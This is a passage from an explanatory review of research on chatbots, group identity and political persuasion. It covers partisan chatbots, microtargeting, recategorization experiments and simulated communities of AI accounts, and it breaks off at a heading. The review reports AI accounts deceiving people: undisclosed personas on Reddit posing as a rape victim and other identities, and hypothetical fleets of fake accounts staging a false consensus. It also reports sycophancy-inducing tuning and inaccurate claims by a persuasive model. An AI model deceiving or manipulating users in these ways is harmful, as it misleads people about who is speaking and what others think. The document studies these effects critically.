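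An agent doesn't always need to be in the user's ingroup to gain trust. Seaborn also describes an experiment in which students in their twenties heard an AI instructor that most took for an older adult. The older students found it credible despite the age difference, because an older voice suited a teacher. The dairy farmer might likewise trust a chatbot that sounds like a good agronomist more than one that claims to be a dairy farmer.

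### "We" and "they" in the models' own text

Even without a persona, a chatbot can pick up talk of "us" and "them" from its training text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) measured this in 77 models. They had each model write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", then used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

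In the 56 models that could continue the two opening words, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "We are" than for "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher for "They are". For example, if 40% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that 56% of its "We are" sentences were positive. Human-written sentences from the kind of web text that developers use for training showed gaps of 68% and 70%. Most of the models did not differ significantly from this human average.

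Some of the gap probably has little to do with group loyalty. Companies and clubs use sentences starting with "We are" to describe themselves on the web, and one of the models produced a sentence about "a group of talented young people". "They are" can refer to objects, such as shoes, as well as people. The test also involves no user, so it cannot show whether a chatbot would take a particular user's side.

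Hu and colleagues further trained three families of older models on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a sentence being positive were 86% higher if it was about "us" than if it was about "them"; afterward they were 361% higher. The odds of a sentence being negative were 83% higher for "them" than for "us" before the training and 550% higher afterward. When the researchers removed both positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" from the posts before training, one of these models ended up about as biased as it had been originally, or less. An operator can therefore make a partisan chatbot by training it on partisan text, and by default its hostility to outsiders will increase more than its warmth toward its own side.

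By contrast, models that developers had fine-tuned on human preferences tended to show smaller gaps than the untuned versions, but the gaps did not vanish in use. In real conversations with ChatGPT, described in the preprint of the same work (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023), the chatbot's "We are" sentences had 71% higher odds of being positive and its "They are" sentences had 40% higher odds of being negative. The users' own sentences showed larger gaps, of 117% and 120%. The chatbot may partly have been echoing the users, but the data can't show how much.

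Later studies have extended these findings to other languages and to the models' internal workings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten Chinese models with Mandarin prompts. The published version, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026), reports that tuning often narrowed the gap in positive and negative tone, but that differences in toxicity were more persistent. In several models, prompts with the Chinese word for "they" that refers only to women led to more toxic text than prompts with the default word.

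Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, looked for the source of the gap inside four models, the newest of them Llama 3 8B. They replaced the signals on individual internal connections with signals from an altered prompt and estimated how much the gap changed. Just 30 connections reproduced a substantial part of it. Disrupting the most important connections reduced the gap more than disrupting the same number at random, but it also made the models worse at judging grammar, completing everyday scenarios and predicting text. Further training changed which connections mattered. A developer therefore cannot expect to remove the gap by disabling a single component. Prama and colleagues caution that the pattern does not mean a model has a social identity.

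These studies leave conversation largely untested. *Truth or Tribe* (2026), a study of ingroup favouritism in models with personas, criticises earlier research for the same reason, since most of it used fixed scenarios. The English-language models in these studies are also several generations older than the chatbots people use today.

### A chatbot with a party and an opinion

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's group identity affects the people who talk to it. In September 2025, 1,983 American adults who identified with or leaned toward one of the two main parties chose the political issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant could correct. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100,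 how strongly they agreed with the statement and how strongly they thought Democrats and Republicans would agree.

Next, each participant had a short conversation, of at most four exchanges, with a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak for the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant. Its first message opened with a phrase such as "From the viewpoint of many Republicans, I agree with you." Party and opinion are hard to separate in everyday politics because people expect their own side to agree with them and the other side to disagree. With the chatbot, Kim and colleagues could vary each while holding the other constant.

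Before the conversation, participants rated their own party an average of 74 degrees on the feeling thermometer and the other party 27, so affective polarization was about 47 points. Perceived issue polarization, the distance between where participants placed the two parties on their statement, was about 50 points. The table shows how each chatbot's effect differed from the effect of one that spoke for the participant's own party and agreed.

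| Outcome | Own party, disagreed | Other party, agreed | Other party, disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −3.12 | −5.29 | −3.02 |
| Warmth toward own party | −2.28 | −1.03 | No clear difference |
| Warmth toward other party | No clear difference | +4.27 | +2.28 |
| Perceived issue polarization | −4.62 | −9.64 | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction with the conversation (1 to 5) | −0.80 | −0.28 | −0.71 |

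The two chatbots that broke expectations both narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party. The one posing as an opponent who agreed with the user made people warmer toward the other party, while the one posing as a fellow partisan who disagreed mainly made them cooler toward their own. Both effects are small compared with the variation between people, at about 0.18 and 0.11 standard deviations.

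Overall, participants did not change their own positions on the issue. There may be an exception on topics other than the economy, where an exploratory breakdown found that people who heard disagreement from their own side moved 2.8 points toward the middle of the scale. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. Results also differed by party. The disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party lowered affective polarization by 5.05 points among Democrats, but by only 1.04 points among Republicans, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

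At least a month later, 1,627 of the participants answered the main questions again, and the differences in affective polarization had faded. After correction for the number of comparisons, one difference remained. People who had talked to the disagreeing chatbot from their own party still thought their party was 3.9 points further from their own view.

Participants most liked the chatbot that agreed with them and presented itself as a member of their own party. After talking to it, they were also more willing to have similar discussions again and trusted AI more. A company that tunes a chatbot on users' ratings would therefore have a reason to make it more like this one, much as such ratings can encourage sycophancy.

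### Did the agreeing chatbot raise polarization?

Every figure in the table is a comparison with the agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party. A difference of −3.12 points could mean that the disagreeing chatbot lowered polarization, that the agreeing one raised it, or both.

The paper's supplement helps to separate these possibilities by comparing scores before and after the conversation. Among people who talked to the agreeing chatbot from their own party, affective polarization rose by 1.76 points (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 3.02). Combining this with the other estimates in the same analysis shows that polarization fell by about 1.0 point with the disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party, 0.9 with the disagreeing chatbot from the other party and 3.0 with the agreeing chatbot from the other party. Of these falls, only the last is clearly different from zero. Nearly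 two-thirds of the apparent benefit of hearing disagreement from one's own side comes from the rise in the comparison group, who heard agreement from their own side.

The experiment can't establish that a like-minded chatbot polarizes people, because everyone in it had a conversation. Before chatting, all participants also wrote about a political issue they cared about and estimated where each party stood, and those tasks alone could have made party identity salient and widened the gap. If the tasks added 1.76 points in every group, the agreeing chatbot had no effect and the other chatbots helped more than the before-and-after figures suggest. The agreeing chatbot caused the whole rise only if the tasks added nothing. A group that filled in the questionnaires without chatting would have made it possible to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the chatbot. Even if the chatbot caused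 the whole rise, one short conversation added only about 0.06 standard deviations. Nobody has shown what months of such conversations would do.

Another problem is that Kim and colleagues told only the disagreeing chatbots to correct the common misperception that people on one's own side all think alike and opponents are extreme. Some of the effect of disagreement may therefore come from a message designed to reduce polarization. This could explain why even an opponent who disagreed, as people would expect, seemed to help. It does not affect the largest result, because the opponent who agreed had no such instruction.

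Many participants also missed the disagreement. Only 53.6% of those who talked to the disagreeing chatbot from their own party said afterwards that it had mostly disagreed with them, perhaps because it was so polite. When Kim and colleagues analysed only the 1,456 people who had read their chatbot's stance correctly, the effect of the agreeing chatbot from the other party grew to −6.15 points, and that of the disagreeing chatbot from their own party stayed at about −3.1. The effect of the disagreeing chatbot from the other party shrank to −1.81, which could be due to chance. This check is useful but weaker than the main analysis, because people who notice polite disagreement may differ from people who don't, and random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable.

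### Whether it matters that users know

Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, but its party still mattered. The clearest evidence is the 5.29-point difference between the two agreeing chatbots, whose instructions differed only in which party to speak for.

However, the chatbot spoke for "many Republicans" or "many Democrats" and did not claim to have a vote. Participants could treat it as a source of information about a party without believing that a program can belong to one. The results fit this reading, since the largest change was in where people thought the other party stood. After talking to a chatbot that spoke for the other party and agreed with them, participants placed that party 11.3 points closer to their own view than the comparison group did. The only difference that lasted was also in a belief about what a party thinks.

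This result is a stronger reason to worry about manipulation than the thermometer scores are. The researchers chose the chatbot's position at random, so the view it attributed to many Democrats may not have been common among them. Participants were somewhat suspicious, rating the chatbot as a poor representative of its party when it broke their expectations and a good one when it met them, but their perception of the parties still changed. If self-categorization theory is right about the influence of group norms, an operator could try to change the farmer's opinions by having an openly artificial chatbot misreport what other farmers think.

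The experiment offers much less support for the idea that a chatbot becomes more persuasive by presenting itself as a member of the user's group. Participants' positions barely changed, whichever party the chatbot spoke for. But this was a hard test because, according to the theory, typical group members are the ones who sway others, and a fellow partisan who disagrees with someone on the issue they care about most does not seem typical. A persona that shared the farmer's views for weeks and then disagreed on one question would have a better chance, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

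Other research suggests that people respond less socially to something they believe is a machine. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people directed more expressive displays at an interviewer they believed was human than at one they believed was a computer, apparently to engage or appease it. A persona that passes as human could therefore gain more from claiming membership than an openly artificial one. Passing as human is not difficult in text. Seaborn cites a 2023 test in which linguists correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a text only 38.9% of the time. Operators of undisclosed AI accounts rely on this difficulty in telling the two apart. But if users are persuaded by arguments, it may hardly matter whether they think the speaker is human. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which talking to a language model weakened people's conspiracy beliefs even when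 they thought it was human.

Seaborn wants designers to act as "uncanny killjoys" who make artificial agents unsettling enough that the average user notices they are artificial. This would make it harder for a chatbot to pass as a fellow farmer, but it would have made little difference to Kim and colleagues' participants, who already knew they were talking to a chatbot and still changed their minds about what Democrats and Republicans believe.

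## Chatbots that appeal to the user's group or redraw its boundaries

A chatbot can make use of the fact that a user is a farmer without claiming to be one itself. It can pick arguments it expects farmers to like, for example that a fertilizer limit would hurt family farms more than corporate ones. Or it can try to change whom the farmer counts as "us", for example by describing farmers and the officials who wrote the limit as neighbours who drink from the same river. Unlike the first approach, this recategorization can make the user's group wider or narrower.

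### Arguments fitted to the user's group

Political microtargeting means sending different messages to different kinds of voters. Language models make this easier because they can write a new message for every reader. According to social identity theory, people should trust a message more if it fits a group they belong to, which is a reason to expect microtargeting to work.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested tailored political messages on 8,587 American adults. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including party, religion, ethnicity and occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote about 200 words in favour of a position on one of four issues, such as sanctions on China. Some participants read a message tailored to one to nine of their real attributes. Others read a message tailored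 to attributes they didn't have, a generic message, or nothing.

Compared with no message, the generic message raised support for the position by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored message by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12. The experiment gives no evidence that tailoring helps. It doesn't show that tailoring backfires either, because the gap between the generic and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance. Neither the number of attributes GPT-4 used nor the choice of attributes made a clear difference.

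Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several explanations. The best arguments for a policy may appeal to most people in much the same way. GPT-4 may also represent the views of particular groups inaccurately, or reduce each group to its most common opinion, so that a Catholic nurse gets a message written for a stereotype of Catholics or nurses. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with two critics that the result does not rule out a benefit from better models or other methods.

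Argyle, Busby and colleagues (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025) reached a similar result in two experiments with Americans, one about immigration (1,862 participants) and one about politics in school classrooms (1,819). Nearly all the approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and messages tailored to people's demographics and views did no better than generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect differences of roughly 1.5 to 2 points between approaches, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

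A debate experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), seems to point the other way. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had the participant's demographic details. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, reports that GPT-4 with the details had 82% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human opponent without them. GPT-4 without the details did not clearly outperform humans, and the review concludes that personalization was crucial. But that conclusion rests on comparing each version of GPT-4 with humans, not with the other version. One version's advantage over humans can be statistically significant and the other's not, even if the two versions differ only slightly.

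Tailoring has also had mixed results when people were asked to give money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed Americans six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and let them give away part of a ten-cent bonus. People and GPT-4.5 had written posts for 24 combinations of age, gender, politics and religion, such as older, religious, right-leaning men. In the first study, with 658 participants, correctly tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, they raised 13.7% of the bonus, about a quarter of a cent more than the 11.1% raised by generic posts. Posts written for a different kind of person raised 11.0%.

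GPT-4.5's tailoring probably didn't produce that gain, because the second study reused the model's posts from the first. The change was in the human writers, who were now members of the public writing for people like themselves. Participants in the second study also rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but gave its wrongly tailored posts only 4.55. Together with Hackenburg and Margetts's results, this suggests that a chatbot becomes little more persuasive by guessing a user's group correctly, and can become less persuasive by guessing wrong. If the dairy farmer is neither a churchgoer nor a conservative, a plain argument would be safer than one that assumes both.

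Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political ads were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality. That would help an advertiser who knows whether a particular farmer is anxious or outgoing, but it is weak evidence about appeals to farmers as a group, which may work differently.

### Quiet tailoring and open appeals

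Most of these experiments tested hidden tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts, as well as Argyle and colleagues, told the model not to mention what it knew about the reader. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an older distinction between matching a message's content to a person and openly signalling that the message is for them. A chatbot that says "as a dairy farmer, you know what this means" is openly signalling.

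Hackenburg and Margetts hid the tailoring because people think less of a message when they realize they have been targeted, so hiding it might give the strongest effect. But an open appeal makes the group identity salient, which should give the group's norms more weight, while quietly choosing arguments to suit the group may not. The weak results for hidden tailoring therefore don't settle whether an open appeal to "people like us" would work.

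### Tailoring compared with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of what makes a chatbot persuasive, covered tailoring and several other techniques. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for two to ten turns.

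The researchers tried three forms of personalization. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that also included details such as age, education, ideology and party. In the third, another model used those details to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for about a twentieth of that.

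This estimate is precise, but it doesn't isolate the effect of group appeals, because the personal information included individual reasons as well as group memberships. The chatbots without this information could also read whatever participants typed, so if a farmer mentioned the farm in the first message, any of them could have used that detail.

The experiments also randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The baseline instructions told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.29 points to the baseline (1.84 to 2.75), a relative gain of 27%. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the audience's own values, for example by describing the fertilizer limit to the farmer as a way to keep the land healthy for the next generation. It did significantly worse than the baseline.

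Another of the eight sets of instructions told the model to show that other people agreed, especially similar or important people. This comes closest to telling the farmer what other farmers think. It added at most 1.37 points, which was the gain from the second-best set.

Across the instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, so other features of fact-heavy replies may have contributed. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

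An operator who wants to turn farmers against the fertilizer limit would therefore probably do better with a chatbot that makes many claims about nitrogen and milk prices than with one that emphasizes the user's identity as a farmer. The operator could also use both approaches. These were single conversations with strangers, and people who talk to the same chatbot for months may come to care more about whether it seems to be on their side.

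### Changing who belongs to "us"

Changing someone's opinion on a policy does not necessarily change how they see the people on the other side. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, participants moved closer to their opponents' position on immigration but were mostly no more likely to see those opponents as reasonable or worthy of respect. To change how people see their opponents, a chatbot might have to try to shift the boundary between the groups directly.

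The best-known theory of how to redraw group boundaries is the common ingroup identity model, developed by the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio. It aims to reduce hostility by using people's bias towards their own group. If people start to see outsiders as members of a larger group that includes themselves, they should extend some of their favouritism to the outsiders, even if nobody persuades them that the outsiders are especially hard-working or kind.

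*Support for Social Change Among Members of Advantaged Groups* describes four ways people can picture two groups: as separate individuals, as two separate groups, as one common group, or as two groups within a larger one, which psychologists call a dual identity. The dairy farmer might think of an official as just Anna, as one of "them", as a fellow resident of the valley, or as an official who is also a fellow resident. *Bridges or Barriers?* gives the example of people with a dual identity as both Latino and American.

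*Dual Identity and Prejudice* notes that a single common identity can threaten what makes each group distinctive, and can make members of a majority less likely to notice and respond to injustice. The larger group may also be less neutral than it sounds. *Think Leader, Think White?* cites evidence that people in the United States strongly associate "American" with "White", so stressing American identity could increase White Americans' prejudice. A dual identity is meant to avoid these problems by letting people keep their identity as members of the smaller group.

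### An experiment on immigration

Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, used a chatbot to try to change how White Americans categorize immigrants from Latin America. They analysed 658 US-born White adults who were not Latine, a gender-neutral word for people of Latin American origin. Each participant first wrote a sentence or two about how the two groups could best coexist, then had five rounds of conversation with a GPT-4o chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned one of four versions:

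- The common identity chatbot stressed a shared place, shared challenges and a shared future, used phrases such as "our society", and played down differences.
- The dual identity chatbot argued that people can be both Latin American and American, and that their differences enrich the country.
- The separate identity chatbot stressed language barriers, conflicting values and the difficulties of living together.
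- The control chatbot changed the subject to technology in everyday life.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they saw Latin American immigrants as part of the same group as themselves, as a separate group, or as both Americans and members of a distinct group. They answered questions about the value of diversity and how willing they were to give to immigrants or act on their behalf, for instance by petitioning. They could also enter an email address to hear from each of three organizations that help immigrants. The table gives each chatbot's effect size (d) compared with the control.

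| Outcome | Common identity | Dual identity | Separate identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees one group | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Sees a dual identity | 0.07 | **0.39** | 0.10 |
| Sees separate groups | **−0.32** | **−0.29** | −0.04 |
| Values diversity | 0.21 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Willing to give | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Willing to act | **0.24** | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Email sign-ups | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.13 |

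Only the four figures in bold are statistically significant. Both inclusive chatbots made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, but neither made them more likely to see everyone as one group, which was the main aim of the common identity chatbot.

The effect on willingness to act is much less certain than the effects on categorization. It is one of 21 comparisons, and the overall test across the four chatbots showed no clear difference. In a further analysis, people who saw less separation were also more willing to act. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned how much separation people saw, so people who already sympathized with immigrants may simply have been more likely both to see less separation and to be willing to act.

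The effect sizes are safer to use than the raw averages. Jeboda and colleagues report an average of 5.23 for dual identity on a scale they describe as running from 1 to 5, which is impossible. The spread of the scores would fit a seven-point scale, so they may have misdescribed the scale. If so, the effect sizes still hold.

### Who remained in the analysis

A bigger problem is that many participants didn't recognize what the common identity chatbot had talked about. When asked to pick its main theme from four options, 65.2% got it wrong, compared with 25.4% for the dual identity chatbot, 8.2% for the separate identity one and 2% for the control. Nearly half of those who got it wrong thought it had talked about dual identities. Two coders who didn't know which chatbot was which correctly classified 97.6% of the common identity conversations, so the chatbot had followed its instructions.

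Jeboda and colleagues planned to exclude everyone who failed this check, but they kept people in the common identity condition who chose the dual identity answer. Even so, they excluded 34.8% of that condition. Under the original rule, the sample fell to 597, with only about 70 people in the common identity condition. The effects on categorization remained, but the link between seeing less separation and being more willing to act was no longer significant.

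Under either rule, leaving out people who misread the conversation weakens the random assignment, as in the experiment with partisan chatbots. Here the failure rates also differed widely between chatbots. Someone who still saw immigrants as a separate group might have been more likely to remember an inclusive conversation as one about differences. Excluding such people would make the inclusive chatbots look more effective than they were. Analyzing everyone assigned to each chatbot would avoid this.

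### Why the divisive chatbot had no detectable effect

The chatbot that stressed separateness had no detectable effect on any outcome. Jeboda and colleagues suggest that people resist openly adversarial descriptions of another group, and that a single conversation loosens group boundaries more easily than it builds them. It would be reassuring if this held generally, but the experiment is weak evidence that it does.

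The sample was too small to rule out modest harm. The published confidence interval for separate categorization corresponds to a d of roughly −0.24 to 0.17. The divisive chatbot is therefore unlikely to have had as large an effect as the inclusive ones, but its effect could have been about half as large. With 178 people in this condition and 197 in the control, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2.

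The divisive chatbot's message was also mild. The researchers told all the chatbots to rely on arguments and avoid emotional appeals, which made the comparison fair but removed much of what makes divisive talk effective. A calm discussion of language barriers conveys little of the threat that Brewer considers the main cause of hostility. The chatbot was also supposed to play down a shared American identity, but it kept bringing it up. A computer analysis of the transcripts found about as much talk of that identity in its conversations as in those of the common identity chatbot.

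Participants had also heard much of this before, since the experiment took place during a period of intense political rhetoric about Latin American immigration. Most brought up immigrants' legal status themselves, often in the first round, so five more rounds on the same theme may have added little. Even the control group had begun by writing about how "these different groups" should coexist, which could have drawn everyone's attention to the division. A divisive chatbot might have more influence when opinions are less settled, such as when a new group arrives that people know little about.

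Finally, a chatbot could make a view harder to change without making it more extreme. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some people argued against their own political opinion while a chatbot defended it. Hearing an apparently knowledgeable chatbot support their own view seems to have discouraged them from reconsidering it. Jeboda and colleagues measured attitudes only once, right after the conversation, so they could not tell whether the divisive chatbot made people more resistant to other views later.

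Better tests would repeat the conversations over weeks and compare calm arguments with emotional ones. Researchers would have to limit these tests, since the aim would be to find out how to make people more prejudiced.

### From categories to behaviour

No version of the chatbot detectably changed email sign-ups, the only behaviour the experiment measured. Signing up was demanding because it meant accepting future messages from an organization. Most people signed up for none, and the average was 0.26 out of a possible three. With so few sign-ups, even a real effect is hard to detect. For example, sign-ups were about a third lower with the divisive chatbot than with the control, but the difference could be due to chance.

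Still, other research also finds that chatbots can change people's feelings or opinions without reliably changing their behavior. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations. Jeboda and colleagues point to petition experiments in which a chatbot's success at changing attitudes did not predict whether people acted.

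The inclusive chatbots had the clearest effects, but recategorization can be harmful because every "us" leaves someone out. A chatbot could use the same talk of shared challenges and a shared future to unite farmers and truck drivers as "working people" and direct them against city dwellers. Jeboda and colleagues didn't measure how participants felt about people outside the larger group. Their chatbots didn't distinguish between immigrants with and without legal status, but many participants did, and some may have accepted a wider "us" that still excluded undocumented immigrants.

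## Online groups simulated by many AI accounts

A single chatbot can tell the dairy farmer what other farmers think of the fertilizer limit, but a set of AI accounts can also pretend to be those farmers. Suppose the farmer joins an online forum with forty active members. One complains about slurry tanks, another posts pictures of calves, and they argue constantly about tractors. But they all agree that the limit will ruin family farms and that no decent farmer will obey it. If one operator runs all forty accounts, the farmer learns what the operator wants but nothing about what other farmers think.

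To imitate a community, the accounts need distinct personas that stay consistent from week to week. They also need a shared memory, so that one member can follow up on another's news, and enough coordination to reply to one another without all saying the same thing. A newcomer may mistake the accounts' agreement for a group norm and, if self-categorization theory is right, shift toward it.

### Conformity to a unanimous group

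The best-known evidence that people go along with a group comes from a 1951 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. He seated a volunteer among seven to nine people who were secretly working for him and asked them all to match lines by length, an easy task. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, the volunteer agreed with them about 32% of the time, according to a summary in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). A single ally who gave the right answer cut this to about 5.5%. When Asch varied the size of the majority, three opponents were enough for the full effect, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

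In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) replicated Asch's conformity experiment with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%. Paying participants for correct answers lowered it to 25%. When the group gave opinions on political statements, participants conformed 38% of the time.

Conformity also depends on who the others are, though the size of the effect varies between experiments. In a 1990 version of Asch's experiment, people conformed publicly 58% of the time when the others were ingroup members and 8% when they were outgroup members. In *Peer influence*, 24 people estimated numbers of dots after seeing one other person's estimate. They matched ingroup members 67.8% of the time and outgroup members 65.4%. This gap may have been much smaller because nobody faced a unanimous group.

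Psychologists distinguish normative influence, where people conform because they want the group to accept them, from informational influence, where they conform because they think the group is probably right. Normative pressure should be weaker online, because the farmer can close the forum, whereas Asch's volunteers had to disagree with people sitting next to them. But a fertilizer rule is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so the farmer has more reason to rely on what others say.

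An operator can make its own accounts unanimous but can't control a forum's real members. The effect of a single ally suggests that one real farmer who calls the rule workable could undo much of the fake accounts' influence. A false consensus should therefore work best in a forum with few real members, or where the fake accounts drive dissenters away.

### Whether people notice AI members of a group

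*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice AI members of a small group. The researchers put 786 adults into 471 groups of three, some entirely human and others with one or two undisclosed AI agents. Each group worked by text chat on a piece of creative writing, an ethical dilemma or a survival ranking. The researchers made some agents supportive and others contrarian. Afterwards, participants said whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they weren't sure.

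Participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 27.6% of the human ones. The difference could be due to chance, and is too small to be of much use anyway. People who knew more about AI did no better. Yet in groups with two people and one AI, a computer model picked out the AI from the chat logs 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The agents used a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". Participants relied on signs such as fast replies or a scripted feel, which were poor guides. Software might therefore detect AI accounts on a forum better than its members can, though whoever runs the accounts could change how they write.

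The agents' behaviour affected how people felt about their teammates. On seven-point scales, participants trusted supportive agents more than contrarian ones (5.57 against 4.87) and found the contrarian agents much more quarrelsome (4.25 against 2.51). They also trusted AI teammates slightly less than human ones, even though they couldn't tell which were which. These ratings don't show whether the agents changed anyone's opinion or made anyone feel part of a group. Each group exchanged only about 35 messages, so it is also unclear whether a persona would hold up over months.

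### Several AI agents compared with one

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two earlier versions of Asch's experiment that used groups of robots. People conformed to the robots in one version but not in the other.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Participants knew the agents were AI. Every version presented the same arguments, so the main difference was how many agents the arguments were divided among. The agents agreed with the participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

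When the agents disagreed with participants, people who faced three agents moved about 0.5 points toward the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved about 0.2 points away from it. Five agents were not clearly more persuasive than one, perhaps because some people resisted such obvious pressure. When the agents agreed with participants, five agents made opinions more extreme than three did, but the effect of neither group clearly differed from that of a single agent.

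Participants felt more pressure in larger groups of agents. In written answers, 20% of those who faced five agents mentioned pressure to agree, compared with 3% of those who faced one. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique. However, the participants who faced five agents were on average about seven years younger than the others, and younger participants tended to report more pressure from five agents. A host program also pointed out that the agents agreed with one another, and some participants said this made them feel left out. Some of the pressure may therefore have been due to the host's remarks or the participants' ages.

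Agreement among the agents didn't make people see them as a better source of information. Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as products of the same system, and so treat agreement among five of them as repetition. This scepticism would not protect a farmer who thinks the accounts belong to people.

It may not extend to factual questions either. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict things such as a stranger's income, with advice from one, three or five AI systems that were each right 70% of the time. Small panels improved accuracy, but larger ones added nothing more. People relied too much on the systems when they all agreed, and a single dissenting system reduced the pressure, much as an ally did in Asch's experiments. Tsuchiya and Baba also cite work in which several AI personas that shared participants' identities encouraged them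 to be more generous, for instance by donating.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents together in groups of 24. Over 40 rounds, members met in random pairs, described the same abstract shape and saw how similar their descriptions were. Participants did not know which partners were AI. When agents made up 12.5% of the group, its members converged on a shared description slightly more than an all-human group did. They converged less when agents made up a third or a half. At 75%, they converged strongly, but the people had moved toward the agents' wording. The group with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with many used "triangle" and "square".

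People in the 75% group adopted the agents' wording but agreed less with the final description than people in the group with few agents did. A newcomer who picks up a forum's language may therefore not have accepted its views. This finding needs replicating, because there seems to have been only one group at each proportion, and the 75% group had only six people. Describing a shape also involves no loyalties, and farmers may resist longer when their livelihoods are at stake.

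### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The forum's users didn't know they were in an experiment. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the study ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

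Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the accounts left more than 1,700 comments and claimed to be, among others, a male rape victim, a domestic violence counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers could not check these identities. The last persona is a particularly strong form of false membership, because someone who appears to argue against their own group's usual position can seem to have no reason to lie. Another program searched users' profiles so that the accounts could tailor their replies.

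PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. How much that matters depends on how often human comments changed anyone's mind. The accounts used both false identities and tailored arguments, and the figure doesn't separate their effects. The researchers decided not to publish their results, so the figure hasn't had the scrutiny a published paper would get. The accounts also seem to have argued individually, so the experiment is better evidence about false identities than about accounts staging agreement with one another.

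The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The moderators called the study psychological manipulation and pointed out that it broke the forum's rules against undisclosed AI. The researchers replied that they had ethics approval, that asking for consent beforehand was impractical and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval, although the lead researcher received a warning. The university later said it was investigating. Ben Lee, Reddit's top lawyer, called the experiment morally and legally wrong, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

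Hiding the AI accounts served a reasonable scientific aim, because people who expect such accounts may be more guarded. Yan and colleagues also hid AI agents, but their participants had agreed to take part in a study and learned the truth afterwards. Such a study can't fully reproduce a conversation about someone's own beliefs in a place they chose to visit, though that kind of conversation is also where an AI account posing as a rape victim could do the most harm.

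### The argument about AI swarms

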